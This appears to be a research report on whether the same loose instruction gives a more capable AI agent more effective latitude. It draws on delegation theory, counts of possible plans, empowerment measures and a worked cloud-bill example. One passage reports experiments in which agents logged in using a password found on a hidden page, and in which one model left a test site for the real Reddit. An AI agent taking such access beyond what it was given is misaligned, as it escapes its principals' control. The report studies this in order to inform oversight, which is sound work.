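# Whether the Same Instruction Gives More Discretion to a More Capable AI Agent

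## The claim and the terms it needs

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or changing files. People mostly direct such agents in ordinary language, and they tend to specify a result but little about how to reach it. One argument in AI governance is that such loosely worded instructions give an agent more room to decide as it becomes more capable, even if the wording stays the same. The argument draws on political science, where scholars expect legislatures to leave more decisions to better-informed agencies. If the argument is right, anyone who gauges the authority of AI systems by reading their instructions will miss some of the growth in that authority.

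Suppose a firm tells an agent to "reduce our cloud bill", which is what the firm pays another company to run its software and store its data. On the first day, the firm gives the agent an administrator's account with that supplier, access to the firm's own code and a company email address. The firm never changes the instruction or the access afterwards. Only the AI model behind the agent changes. The first agent can reliably do no more than list idle servers. The second can also resize and delete servers. The third can rewrite the firm's software so that it needs fewer servers, renegotiate contracts, and move the firm to another supplier over several weeks.

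### The argument

In premises and a conclusion, it runs as follows:

1. The instruction fixes an end, a lower bill, and leaves at least some of the means open.
2. A more capable agent can do what the weaker one could, and can also use further means and carry out longer plans.
3. Some of those further means and plans lead to materially different outcomes, and break neither the instruction nor any condition attached to it.
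4. So the same words allow the more capable agent to bring about more.

The first premise holds for many instructions that people give to AI agents. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of delegation that goes wrong, argues that users who give vague instructions hand over considerable authority about how to do the work along with the work itself. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed agents, includes only systems that can take a high-level task without step-by-step instructions. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2025) discusses a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction does not specify which platform to use, what to sell or how to find customers. The argument does not apply when an instruction specifies the means. For example, "delete these four servers on Friday" leaves the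 third agent no more to decide than the second.

The third premise is the most open to dispute, because an instruction can fail to forbid something without allowing it. James Madison took the permissive view in *Federalist* 44: "wherever the end is required, the means are authorized". The political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran quote this line at the start of *Delegating Powers* (1999), their book on how the US Congress hands decisions to agencies. American agency law is close to Madison's view in that, as Kolt notes, it extends an agent's authority to acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. But it also requires the agent to infer reasonably what the principal wants, and sometimes to go back and ask. Kolt also cites Tamar Frankel, a scholar of fiduciary law, who observed that the purposes for which people may use a delegated power are narrower than those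 for which they can use it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) applies similar caution to software, arguing that an agent's technical ability to perform an operation is poor evidence that it is allowed to, and that this evidence gets weaker as the agent's interface becomes more general.

The manager who wrote "reduce our cloud bill" might not agree that the instruction covered a change of supplier, but would hardly object to the agent resizing a server that runs at a tenth of its capacity. The argument holds if the instruction covers even some of the new means. How much the argument proves depends on how many are covered, which is a matter for its formal version.

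### Principals, agents and loose instructions

Economists and lawyers call the party who gives a task the *principal* and the party who carries it out the *agent*. Here the firm is the principal. Its agent could also be an employee, just as a legislature's agent could be a public agency. There is no agreed definition of an AI agent; the definition based on tools follows Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) includes AI systems among the possible delegators, so if the third cloud agent assigned another AI system to rewrite the firm's software, the cloud agent would be both the firm's agent and the other system's principal.

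An *underspecified instruction* leaves open what to do, to which object, by what means or how far to go. "Reduce our cloud bill" leaves all of these open. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), which covers instructions for running software infrastructure, separates vague intent from a vague target. "Do something about server 14" identifies the target but not the intended action. If the firm owns three old test servers, "Delete the old test server" leaves the agent to guess which one. *AM-Bench* (2026) sorts the gaps into unclear goals, unclear constraints and missing context. It advises users to say whether the agent may only inspect a report or also modify the system it came from, and whether they want a diagnosis, a proposed change or an applied change, none of which the firm has specified for its cloud bill.

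*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) uses "underspecification" differently, to mean the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal without a concrete specification of how. The paper lists it, with long-term planning, among four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency. By this definition, the third cloud agent has more underspecification than the first even though their instructions are identical, so using the term this way assumes much of the conclusion. Keeping "underspecified" for the instruction and describing the agent separately is clearer.

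### What the words leave open and what the agent can do

*Formal discretion* is the set of choices that the wording of an instruction or statute, including any conditions, leaves to the agent. Epstein and O'Halloran give examples of how Congress sets it when drafting laws. In 1973 Congress raised Social Security benefits by exactly 11 percent, which left the executive branch no choice. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required industries to use the "best available control technology" and left the Environmental Protection Agency to define "best". Conditions reduce formal discretion, so Epstein and O'Halloran subtract them in their index of discretion. If the firm added "ask the finance director before committing more than $10,000", formal discretion would shrink even though the order to cut the bill stayed the same. All three cloud agents have the same formal discretion because their instructions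 have the same wording.

*Effective latitude* is the range of materially different outcomes the agent can bring about without breaking its instruction. The first agent's range is narrow because it can only put a server on the list or leave it off, and the bill falls only if an employee acts on the list. The third agent can leave the firm with leaner software, a new contract or a different supplier. An agent that learns a second way to delete the same server can do more than before, but its latitude has not grown, because the outcome is materially the same.

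*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) summarises a related distinction by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. Formal authority is the official right to decide, while real authority goes to whoever controls information and initiative. These terms correspond only loosely to formal discretion and effective latitude. An AI system that picks the options a manager sees can acquire real authority while the manager keeps final approval, so even the first agent's list of idle servers may influence the firm more than the agent's narrow latitude suggests.

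*Reach* is the set of acts and plans an agent can carry out, whether or not it has permission. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in nearly this sense, and distinguishes reach from the accuracy of the agent's beliefs and from the match between its values and the principal's. The paper adds that greater reach changes which decisions an agent faces. For example, only the third cloud agent will have to answer a supplier who offers a discount for a three-year commitment, so a firm that was delighted with the first agent's lists has little evidence of how the third would respond.

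*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) combines reach and permission in its definition of a "delegation envelope". The envelope consists of the available actions that pass the tests of meaning, evidence, procedure and institutional authority set by the terms of the delegation. The agent may act alone inside the envelope, must ask at its boundary, and must escalate or abstain outside it. The tests come from the principal and the available actions depend on the agent, so a change in either the tests or the agent can enlarge the envelope.

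Part of an agent's reach is its *planning horizon*, the length of the chain of steps it can complete reliably. To change suppliers, the third agent has to copy the data, test each program in its new place, switch the users over and end the old contract, and a mistake early on can spoil everything after it. The nearest published measure is in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. For each model, it gives the length of task at which a fitted curve predicts success at a chosen rate, such as half the time. Length here means the time a human expert needs, so it measures the task's difficulty, not how long an agent can run unattended. METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so working through a very long list of idle servers would not show a long horizon. METR's tasks are also self-contained,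 with clear criteria of success. The cloud-bill task is not self-contained and lacks such criteria, so a model's horizon on METR's scale probably overstates what it could manage there.

The agent's *informational advantage* is what it knows about the consequences of its choices that the principal does not. After a week in the accounts, the third agent may know which programs can tolerate an interruption and which contract clause triggers a penalty, while the manager knows neither. Tai (2013), in *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators*, describes better access to information as the standard reason for having public agencies and also as a persistent concern, since an agency can use what it knows to pursue policies its political leaders would reject. Tai's own model explores an exception, in which leaders could obtain the information themselves but still do better by relying on an agency.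 Kolt points out that principals may also know little about an AI agent's abilities before they put it to work. This matters for the argument because a firm that has not noticed what its new agent can do has no reason to tighten the instruction.

*Drift* is the gap between what the agent does with its discretion and what the principal would have wanted. The term comes from the study of bureaucracy. In *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (1999), Epstein and O'Halloran apply it to an agency's ability to enact policies other than those preferred by the coalition that passed the law. Suppose the third cloud agent picks a cheap supplier with slow customer support, when the firm would gladly have paid more for better support. The agent has drifted, even though it lowered the bill and followed its instruction. An agent can drift without having interests of its own, because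 people often leave something they care about out of an objective. An agent with wide latitude would not drift if it always chose as the firm would have, and the first agent could drift within its narrow limits by leaving the wrong servers off the list.

### The grant effect and the reach effect

The *grant effect* is the increase in discretion that results when a principal chooses to give a more capable agent looser instructions or wider permissions. For example, a firm may replace "list our idle servers" with "reduce our cloud bill", or keep the first instruction but drop a rule that a person must approve each deletion. The *reach effect* is the increase in effective latitude that results when a more capable agent can do more under the same instruction and permissions.

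The political-science finding concerns the grant effect. Epstein and O'Halloran treat the amount of discretion as something Congress chooses. Legislators weigh the expertise they gain from an agency against the control they lose, and the theory predicts that they will delegate more in complex policy areas, where the agency's experts have most to add. In this theory, an agency gets more discretion because Congress writes a different law. The claim about AI agents concerns the reach effect, in which the instruction stays the same. Evidence that legislatures give vaguer mandates to experts therefore cannot by itself show that a fixed mandate gives more discretion to a more capable agent.

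The firm in the example hands out its accounts on the first day to keep the effect of permissions separate from the other effects. If the second agent could delete servers only because the firm had just given it the password, the change would be a grant of permission. Supervision must also be kept separate. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes five versions of an agent with the same model, tools and request, which differ only in the user's role, from operator to observer. A developer can therefore change how independently an agent works without changing its capability or the user's words.

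In practice both effects will often occur together, since a firm impressed by a new agent will probably check it less. They can also oppose each other, because a nervous firm may add conditions when it adopts a stronger model. Latitude will then rise or fall depending on whether those conditions cover the model's new means.

The distinction determines what data to collect when tracking how much AI systems decide. An *instruction-based measure* computes delegated authority from the text of instructions and their conditions, without data on what the agent can do. It can register a grant of authority if the principal writes it down. It would give the same reading for all three cloud agents, although the first produces a list and the third can change the firm's supplier. A measure of capability alone leaves out the instructions and their conditions, and a very capable agent under tight conditions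 may decide very little. Anthropic reaches a similar view from its own work, finding that neither capability evaluations nor measurements of use give a complete picture of autonomy on their own.

Responsibility also differs between a grant and the reach effect. Somebody makes a grant, usually on a date that an auditor can find, but the reach effect may leave no such record. A vendor can replace the model behind an agent with a more capable one, and the firm will then have delegated more without deciding to.

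This report considers whether the reach effect exists and how large it is. It starts with logical argument and formal models of delegation, then turns to coded statutes and the history of public agencies, and then to experiments on AI agents and records of agents in use. Together, this evidence can be used to test the instruction-based measures.

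## Why a fixed instruction can allow more as an agent's ability grows

Let P be the plans that an instruction and its conditions do not forbid, and let F(k) be the plans that an agent of ability k can carry out. The agent's options under the instruction are the plans in both sets, P ∩ F(k). Suppose a more capable agent, with ability m, can do everything the first agent can. Every plan in F(k) is then also in F(m), so if P stays the same, every plan in P ∩ F(k) is also in P ∩ F(m). The more capable agent therefore has all of the first agent's options, and it has more if it can carry out even one plan in P that the first agent cannot.

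The same reasoning applies to effective latitude, which concerns outcomes. If each plan leads to some outcome, adding plans to a set keeps every outcome the set already led to and may add others.

This argument is not specific to AI. The set theory is unlikely to be controversial, but people can dispute which plans belong in P, whether more capable agents keep all the abilities of weaker ones, and how much the overlap grows.

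### How quickly plans multiply

Of the second and third cloud agents, the weaker one can list, resize and delete servers, and it can reliably complete plans of four steps. If it may use any of these three actions at each step, it has 3⁴ = 81 possible plans. The more capable one can also rewrite software and deal with suppliers, and it can complete plans of eight steps, so it has 5⁸ = 390,625. The number of plans is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of steps. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) uses the same rule.

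Suppose the firm notices and forbids the more capable agent to deal with suppliers. The agent still has four means for each of the eight steps, which allows 4⁸ = 65,536 plans. The ban removes 83 percent of its plans but leaves it with about 800 times as many as the weaker agent had. Even if the firm banned three of the five means, 2⁸ = 256 plans would remain.

Most of the growth comes from the longer planning horizon. With five means but only four steps, the agent would have 625 plans, and with three means and eight steps it would have 6,561. The number of plans is the number of means raised to the power of the number of steps, so banning a means lowers the base, while a longer horizon raises the exponent. These figures count only plans that use every step. An agent that can take eight steps can also stop after four, so it keeps the weaker agent's 81 plans.

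### Yardsticks for latitude

Counting plans exaggerates the growth, because many plans end in the same outcome. Deleting server A and then server B has the same result as deleting B and then A. Jung and colleagues describe an agent with 100 available acts, 99 of which lead to one state and the last to another, so it has only two distinct choices. In another of their examples, two acts over five steps make 32 plans, but from one starting point these plans also give the agent only two distinct choices.

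Suppose the firm is affected only by how often the agent uses each means, not by the order. The weaker agent's 81 plans then lead to 15 distinct outcomes, and the more capable agent's 390,625 plans lead to 495. Latitude grows 33-fold, while the number of plans grows about 4,800-fold.

| Agent | Means | Steps | Plans | Distinct outcomes if order is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent | 3 | 4 | 81 | 15 |
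| Abler agent, only the original means | 3 | 8 | 6,561 | 45 |
| Abler agent, no dealings with suppliers | 4 | 8 | 65,536 | 165 |
| Abler agent, all means | 5 | 8 | 390,625 | 495 |

Economists who study freedom of choice ran into the same problem when they tried to rank sets of options. Pattanaik and Xu proved in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990) that three plausible axioms imply that sets must be ranked by their number of options, a rule they called naive. The axioms are that all sets with one option offer equal freedom, that two options offer more freedom than one, and that adding the same new option to two sets leaves their ranking unchanged. As van Hees recounts in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (2004), this rule implies that a choice between a train and a red car offers no more freedom than a choice between a blue car and a red car.

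One solution is to count only differences that matter to somebody. *Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2025) treats two outcomes as the same for a person if she would be indifferent between them under any preferences she might have. It defines a person's freedom as her influence over the outcomes that matter to her, and her power over others as her influence over the outcomes that matter to them. In one example, three people take turns choosing among three objects, and the last two have the same tastes. The first chooser can produce three different results for the other two together, but only two for the second chooser alone. For the cloud agent, we would count only outcomes that differ for the firm, though the count may be different for its accountants than for its engineers.

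Sorting outcomes into same and different still ignores how different they are, and accounting for that is hard. Van Hees considers options at equal distances, such as holidays of one, two, three and four weeks. He keeps the rule that single options offer equal freedom and adds a second rule about distance. Under the second rule, a new option helps a set more if it is further from the set's nearest member, and a set already ahead stays ahead if the new option is at least as far from it as from its rival. The sets {1} and {4} start out equal. Adding the three-week holiday to both puts {1, 3} ahead of {3, 4}, and then adding the two-week holiday to both keeps {1, 2, 3} ahead of {2, 3, 4}. But adding the two-week holiday first and the three-week holiday second puts {2, 3, 4} ahead, so no ranking satisfies both rules. Van Hees gets a similar contradiction when he measures distance to the farthest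 member.

When the outcomes open to a more capable agent include all those open to a less capable one, the same instruction still gives it at least as much latitude. How much more latitude it has depends on the measure used.

A principal may care less about the number of outcomes than about how good or bad they can be. The spread in value is the gap, by the principal's own judgement, between the best and worst outcomes the agent can bring about within its instruction. *Notes on Effective Freedom* (Foster 2010) discusses a ranking that gives no value to options the chooser would not take. That suits someone choosing for herself, but a firm whose agent does the choosing must also consider options the firm itself would never take, such as a three-year contract with a failing supplier. One weakness of the spread is that it measures only the extremes. Van Hees makes this complaint about similar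 measures of freedom, under which people allowed to voice only far-left and far-right opinions are as free as people who may also voice many opinions in between.

### Empowerment

Empowerment is a measure from information theory of how far an agent's actions determine later states. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), treat the link between what an agent does and what its sensors later register as a communication channel, and define empowerment as the capacity of that channel:

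empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is the sequence of actions, S is the later sensor reading, and I is their mutual information, the number of bits of information that one provides about the other. The maximum is taken over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. Empowerment is zero if the result is the same whatever the agent does. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes that empowerment reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes when each sequence of actions has only one possible result. On the figures above, the weaker cloud agent has 3.9 bits of empowerment and the more capable one has 9.0. Unlike a plain count of outcomes, empowerment gives less weight to those the agent can produce only by luck.

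Two changes would turn empowerment into a measure of effective latitude. First, S should record what the principal cares about. Klyubin and colleagues use what the agent perceives, so turning a page with the left hand and turning it with the right are different results if the agent can feel its hands. Second, the actions should include only permitted ones. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) does something similar with "feasible empowerment", which it computes only over action sequences within an agent's budget. Replacing the budget with an instruction would express the overlap of P and F(k) in bits.

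Empowerment can also fall as plans get longer, but only when the agent cannot stop early, so this does not contradict the argument. In a small world with three states and two actions, Jung and colleagues found that the effective number of outcomes from one state rose from 1.71 with one step to 2.17 with two, then fell to 2.02 with five. One of the three states is a trap that the agent cannot leave, and every plan has to run its full length. An agent free to stop and wait after two steps would keep its two-step options, so a longer horizon could not reduce its empowerment.

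A more serious problem is that empowerment ignores what anyone wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a robot that can give a person one of two control panels. The first has seven switches that do nothing useful, and over three steps it gives the person 9 bits of empowerment. The second lets the person reach any of four goals but gives only 3.7 bits. Even in 50,000 simulated situations without such useless switches, empowerment had a rank correlation of only 0.58 with a score based on how well the person could attain goals. The paper is about human power, but the same problem applies to AI agents. A cloud agent that can rename ten thousand files however it likes has enormous empowerment but hardly any latitude that the firm would notice.

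Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimated empowerment from records of what agents did and what happened next. Their score is based on the actions an agent actually takes, not the maximum over all it could take, so it is closer to the latitude an agent uses than to the latitude it has. On simulated airline customer service, three Qwen2.5 models with the same tools scored 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74, from smallest to largest. This fits the argument, although three models from one family and 50 tasks are weak evidence. On retail tasks the order reversed, because the smaller models invented invalid tool calls and the varied error messages they got back raised their scores. All three models completed only 3 to 7 percent of the retail tasks, so the measure seems to work only for agents that are at least somewhat competent.

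### Accuracy, alignment and reach

Whether a principal benefits when an agent has more latitude depends on the agent's knowledge and goals. Herrmann and colleagues add accuracy, alignment and reach, one at a time, to their model of delegation.

Start with beliefs alone. The agent has the principal's values and faces the same decisions, but the principal does not know exactly what the agent believes. She "values" the agent, in their terminology, if for every possible decision she expects letting the agent choose to be at least as good as any option she could pick herself. She "totally trusts" the agent if, on learning only that the agent expects some quantity X to be at least t, she also expects X to be at least t. In symbols, with the principal's expectation on the outside and the agent's on the inside:

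E_principal[X | E_agent(X) ≥ t] ≥ t, for every X and t

A theorem by Dorst and others from 2021 shows that the two conditions are equivalent.

In one example, there are two possible states, a and b, which the principal thinks are equally likely. The agent assigns a probability of 0.8 to a when a is true, and 0.9 to b when b is true. One bet pays 1 in a and loses 1 in b, and a second bet does the opposite. The principal's expected gain from either bet is zero. The agent takes the first bet in state a, where it expects to gain 0.6, and the second in state b, where it expects to gain 0.8. It wins in either state, so delegating is worth 1 to the principal. She should also delegate every other decision about these two states, because the agent's beliefs are closer to the truth than hers in both.

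Herrmann and colleagues prove that when values can differ too, a principal who is willing to delegate every decision must see the agent as almost perfectly aligned. Once she knew what it believed and wanted, the agent would have to prefer every act that she strictly preferred. Suppose this fails, so that for some set of beliefs and wants the agent would choose act y while she, knowing them, would prefer act x. She could then face a choice between two options that are identical unless the agent has exactly those beliefs and wants, in which case one becomes x and the other y. The agent would take the option containing y, so she would do better to choose for herself. The proof assumes that the available acts are varied enough to allow such combinations, and that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and wants.

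When a principal delegates a narrower set of decisions, she can disagree more with the agent and still do at least as well by delegating. Suppose the agent decides only whether to buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. The principal puts the chance of rain at 50 percent. The agent will later put it at either 60 or 40 percent, but she thinks these estimates are far too cautious. She believes that it will certainly rain if the agent says 60 percent and certainly won't if it says 40. Whatever the ticket costs, she expects to do at least as well by letting the agent decide as by deciding now. At 50 cents, for instance, she expects the agent to buy only when it is going to rain. They could still disagree about a purchase. If the ticket cost 90 cents and the agent said 60 percent, she would buy and the agent would not.

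When an agent's reach differs from the principal's, she has to compare the decisions she would face with those the agent would face. In Herrmann and colleagues' example, Alice can open three boxes containing random gains or losses. Bob can open the same three and two more, which contain only gains. They have the same beliefs, values and rule for when to open a box. Each one's score is the average losses from wrong decisions minus the average gains from right ones, so lower is better. Alice scores −0.11 and Bob −1.57, so she should delegate to him even though he is no wiser than she is, and even if he charges a fee smaller than the difference. Herrmann and colleagues add that greater reach can also make matters much worse if it includes much worse options.

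In this model, the principal makes her judgement before she knows which decisions will come up. If a more capable agent faces a wider range of decisions than she considered, that judgement no longer covers the whole range, even if the new agent is exactly as accurate and well aligned as the old one. She also moves away from the ticket example, where a good deal of disagreement did no harm, and towards the case where nearly any disagreement can do harm. Herrmann and colleagues assume that both parties maximise expected utility, but concede that this rarely holds in practice, particularly for AI systems built on neural networks.

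### Discretion as permission

A lawyer might object that discretion is permission, and that learning a skill doesn't give anyone permission to use it. A clerk who learns to forge signatures, for example, has no more authority than before.

The objection is correct about formal discretion. But the argument concerns the actions in P that the agent can take, and a permission has no effect until someone can use it. If a library lets a reader borrow any book and she then learns Russian, she can read more of its books without any new permission. The forging clerk's case differs because P never included forgery.

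The objection has more force against the way the model defines P, since not forbidding a plan is different from authorising it. If P instead contains only plans that the principal authorised, it is smaller, but the same set reasoning applies, and latitude still grows if P contains a single plan that is new to the agent and leads to a new outcome. A firm that authorised resizing servers probably also authorised resizing 300 of them on a schedule that follows customer demand, which only the more capable agent can work out. Latitude would stay the same only if the firm had authorised exactly what the weaker agent could do, and few people who write instructions know an agent's limits that precisely. Courts have to settle similar questions when an agency claims that an old statute gives it a new power.

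An agent with greater reach can also do more forbidden things, and it can be hard to tell these from what is permitted. Song and colleagues altered a test based on a shop's administration site so that agents had to find a username and password on a hidden page before they could start their tasks. GPT-4o with a memory of one previous step logged in on 137 of 182 attempts, while the same model without memory failed to log in. One could argue that logging in was permitted because the tasks required it, or that it wasn't because the agent had found the password rather than been given it. In another of their tests, one model left the test's copy of Reddit for the real website in 40 percent of its runs. This raised its empowerment score, although the model was doing poorly at its tasks. A score that ignores permission will count leaving the test site as latitude.

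### Better inference of intent

The next objection adds a third set to the model. A more capable agent should be better at working out what its principal wants. Let A(k) be the plans that an agent of ability k believes its principal would accept. A well-behaved agent chooses only plans that are in all three sets: P, F(k) and A(k). As ability grows, F(k) expands but A(k) may shrink, because the agent recognises more of what would annoy the principal. For example, the more capable cloud agent might realise that the firm would hate a change of supplier, although nobody said so.

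This could happen, but it would take a lot of inference. If the abler agent rules out both rewriting software and dealing with suppliers, it has the same three means as the weaker agent but still has 6,561 plans, or 45 distinct outcomes, because it can plan further ahead. To have fewer than 81 plans, it would have to rule out all but one means.

There are also limits to what any agent can infer. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that if a hundred different goals lead a person to behave in only two observable ways, an observer can learn at most one bit about which goal the person has. A manager who would welcome a new supplier and one who would strongly object might both write "reduce our cloud bill". No agent, however capable, could tell them apart from those words alone. Checking emails and past decisions may help, as may asking the manager. But sometimes the manager has never thought about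 suppliers and has no view to discover.

An agent can also know what its principal wants without wanting it too. In Herrmann and colleagues' model, accuracy and alignment are separate factors, and only an aligned agent has a reason to narrow its choices as its understanding improves. Even then, the agent is limiting itself. The principal has not reduced the agent's latitude and has to rely on its judgement about where the limit lies. If that judgement is good, better inference reduces drift, which may matter more to the firm than latitude does. Experiments can test whether more capable agents do interpret loose instructions more narrowly, and whether they ask when unsure.

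### Lists of permitted acts

An instruction can state a goal or list what the agent may do. "Reduce our cloud bill" allows any means, including ones nobody has thought of, while "You may list, resize and delete servers" allows only those three actions. One might therefore argue that only instructions that state goals allow more as an agent's ability grows, and that a principal can prevent this by listing permitted actions instead.

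A list of permitted acts keeps out new kinds of act, which are a large part of the growth. In the table, holding the abler agent to the original three means reduces its distinct outcomes from 495 to 45. That is still three times the weaker agent's 15, because the list does not limit how an agent combines the acts on it. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks of different sizes between rods, has a very short list of legal moves. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step before each move, their agents' empowerment in this puzzle fell from 0.29 to 0.09 bits. The legal moves were the same, and only the agents' skill in using them differed.

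How much a list restricts an agent also depends on how general its entries are. "Delete server 14" means the same for every agent, but what an agent can achieve with "send an email" depends on how persuasively it writes, and "run code" covers nearly everything a computer can do. A list with such general entries allows more as the agent's ability grows, much as a goal does.

The objection succeeds completely when the list contains whole plans rather than acts, as in "delete these four servers on Friday". But someone at the firm then has to work out the plan, which is much of the work the firm wanted to delegate.

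### When the argument holds

For latitude to grow under a fixed instruction, four conditions are enough:

1. The instruction permits some plans that the weaker agent cannot carry out.
2. The abler agent can carry out at least one of those plans, and it leads to an outcome that the principal would regard as materially different from any the weaker agent could bring about.
3. The abler agent keeps the abilities of the weaker one.
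4. The instruction, its conditions and the agent's access stay the same.

The first condition limits this growth because the overlap can never be larger than P. Once an agent can carry out every permitted plan, further ability does not enlarge the overlap. A fairly weak agent already reaches this limit with "resize server 14 to the next size down", but it is hard to say where the limit is for "reduce our cloud bill".

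Limits on results restrict an agent's discretion more reliably than limits on methods. If the firm adds "change nothing that our customers could notice", the condition applies even to methods the firm has never heard of, whereas a ban on contacting suppliers rules out only that method. Some conditions exclude more of the new plans as the agent improves. "Do nothing that our engineers could not check in an hour" would exclude few of the weaker agent's plans and probably most of the more capable agent's longest plans. Both conditions depend on someone being able to tell whether the agent has complied, which may get harder as plans become more complex.

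The third condition can fail because a new model may be worse than its predecessor at some things. Each agent can then produce outcomes the other can't, and whether latitude has grown depends on the measure used. If a firm replaces an agent that is good at rewriting software with one that is good at negotiating, the number of possible outcomes might fall while the spread in their value rises.

The principal has the most control over the fourth condition. A firm that expects a more capable model can tighten or loosen the instruction before the model arrives. Formal models of delegation are mostly about that choice.

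## Models in which better-informed agents are given more discretion

Economists and political scientists have long modelled how much freedom a principal should give an agent who knows more than she does but has slightly different aims. In most of these models, the principal knows how skilled the agent is and writes the instruction accordingly, so they describe the grant effect. Their standard result is that a better-informed agent gets more discretion, as long as its aims are close enough to the principal's.

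### Delegate or decide alone

Suppose the firm has to decide how much to cut from its yearly cloud bill. The right cut depends on how much computing its customers will need, and is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to R million dollars. The firm's loss is the square of the difference between the actual cut and the right one, so missing by $200,000 is four times as bad as missing by $100,000.

A firm that decides alone does best by choosing the midpoint, R/2. Its average loss is the variance of the right cut, which is R²/12, or 0.083 when R is 1.

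The agent may be able to discover the right cut, but it prefers to cut b more than that, perhaps because its instruction mentions the bill and not the customers. This b is the agent's *bias*. An agent that always discovers the right cut always overshoots by b, which costs the firm b². Now suppose the agent discovers it only with probability q. When it fails, it cuts R/2 + b, and the firm's expected loss is b² + R²/12. The average over both cases is:

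loss from delegating = q·b² + (1 − q)(b² + R²/12) = b² + (1 − q)R²/12

This is less than R²/12, the loss from deciding alone, when

b² < qR²/12

With R = 1, the firm should delegate to an agent that has a 20% chance of knowing the answer (q = 0.2) only if the agent's bias is below 0.13, or $130,000. For an agent with q = 0.8, the limit is 0.26, or $260,000. The second agent is four times as likely to know the answer, but the limit only doubles because losses grow with the square of the bias.

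The equal chances, squared losses and constant bias come from the economist Bengt Holmström's 1984 work. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) restates his benchmark. The probability q follows *Spatial Models of Delegation* (Bendor and Meirowitz, 2004), which treats a less expert agent as one that sometimes fails to observe the facts. Epstein and O'Halloran applied the same trade-off to Congress in 1994. In their model, legislators choose how far an agency may move policy, and the agency knows more than they do about a policy's effects.

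### Setting a ceiling

A principal can also delegate within limits. In Holmström's model, the principal chooses which decisions to permit, and the agent picks among them. If the agent is fully informed and always wants to cut too much, the firm only needs to set a ceiling, c, on the cut.

When the right cut s is below c − b, the agent cuts s + b, as it wishes, and costs the firm b². When s is higher, the agent cuts c. The firm's average loss is

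[b²(c − b) + ((R − c)³ + b³)/3] / R

The slope of this expression with respect to c is [b² − (R − c)²]/R, which is zero at c = R − b. Under that ceiling, the agent cuts R − b whenever the right cut lies between R − 2b and R. The firm would choose the same cut if it knew only that the right cut was in that range, because R − b is the midpoint.

The best ceiling leaves the agent unconstrained in a share 1 − 2b/R of cases. With R = 1 and b = 0.2, the ceiling is $800,000 and the agent is unconstrained in 60 percent of cases. The firm's average loss is 0.029, compared with 0.040 if it delegates without a ceiling. With R = 2 and the same bias, the agent is unconstrained in 80 percent of cases. A ceiling also lets the firm gain from delegating to more biased agents. With R = 1, the firm gains from delegating to a fully informed agent if the agent's bias is below 0.5, but without a ceiling the bias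 must be below 0.29.

The same calculation works for an agent that is only sometimes informed. Keeping R = 1 and b = 0.2, the firm should set these ceilings:

| Chance that the agent discovers the right cut | Best ceiling | Firm's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $520,000 | 0.077 |
| 50% | $570,000 | 0.066 |
| 80% | $800,000 | 0.048 |
| 100% | $800,000 | 0.029 |

With no information, the agent would cut $700,000 and the firm would prefer a cut of $500,000. A low ceiling prevents much of this excess, but it also blocks large cuts that the agent knows are right. Once the agent's chance of being informed passes about 76 percent, the harm from blocking those cuts outweighs the benefit of preventing excessive ones, and the best ceiling jumps to $800,000.

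The ceiling rises in this table because the firm raises it. Suppose instead that the firm keeps the $520,000 ceiling and replaces the 20 percent agent with the 80 percent one. The new agent chooses a cut below the ceiling in 26 percent of cases, up from 6 percent, because it more often knows that a small cut is right. The firm's loss falls from 0.077 to 0.058. The better-informed agent uses its discretion more, although it is allowed to make only the same cuts as its predecessor.

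### Allies and uncertainty

One generalisation from these models is the *ally principle*, according to which a principal prefers agents whose aims are close to hers and gives them more authority. Gersen and Vermeule (2012), in *Delegating to Enemies*, call it a conventional starting point in economics, political science and law, though they add that history contains many exceptions. Both parts of the principle hold in the cloud example. A lower b reduces the firm's loss, so the firm prefers that agent, and it raises the share 1 − 2b/R, so the agent gets more freedom.

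The principle applies only when the agents are otherwise alike. With R = 1, the firm's loss is 0.077 with an agent that has a bias of 0.1 and knows the answer 20 percent of the time, but 0.057 with an agent that has a bias of 0.2 and knows the answer 80 percent of the time. The firm should choose the second agent, even though its aims are further from the firm's.

According to the *uncertainty principle*, delegation is worth more when the principal is less sure what to do. The gain from full delegation to an informed agent is R²/12 − b², where R measures the principal's uncertainty and b is the agent's bias. With a bias of 0.2, the gain rises from 0.043 when R is 1 to 0.293 when R is 2.

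R describes the problem and q describes the agent, but they are easy to confuse because both raise the bias a principal should tolerate. Epstein and O'Halloran's prediction that Congress delegates more in complex policy areas is mainly about R. When a firm upgrades its AI agent, q rises but R stays the same, because the cloud bill is as hard to understand as before. Evidence that legislatures give more discretion on harder subjects therefore supports only part of the claim that more capable agents receive more discretion on the same subject.

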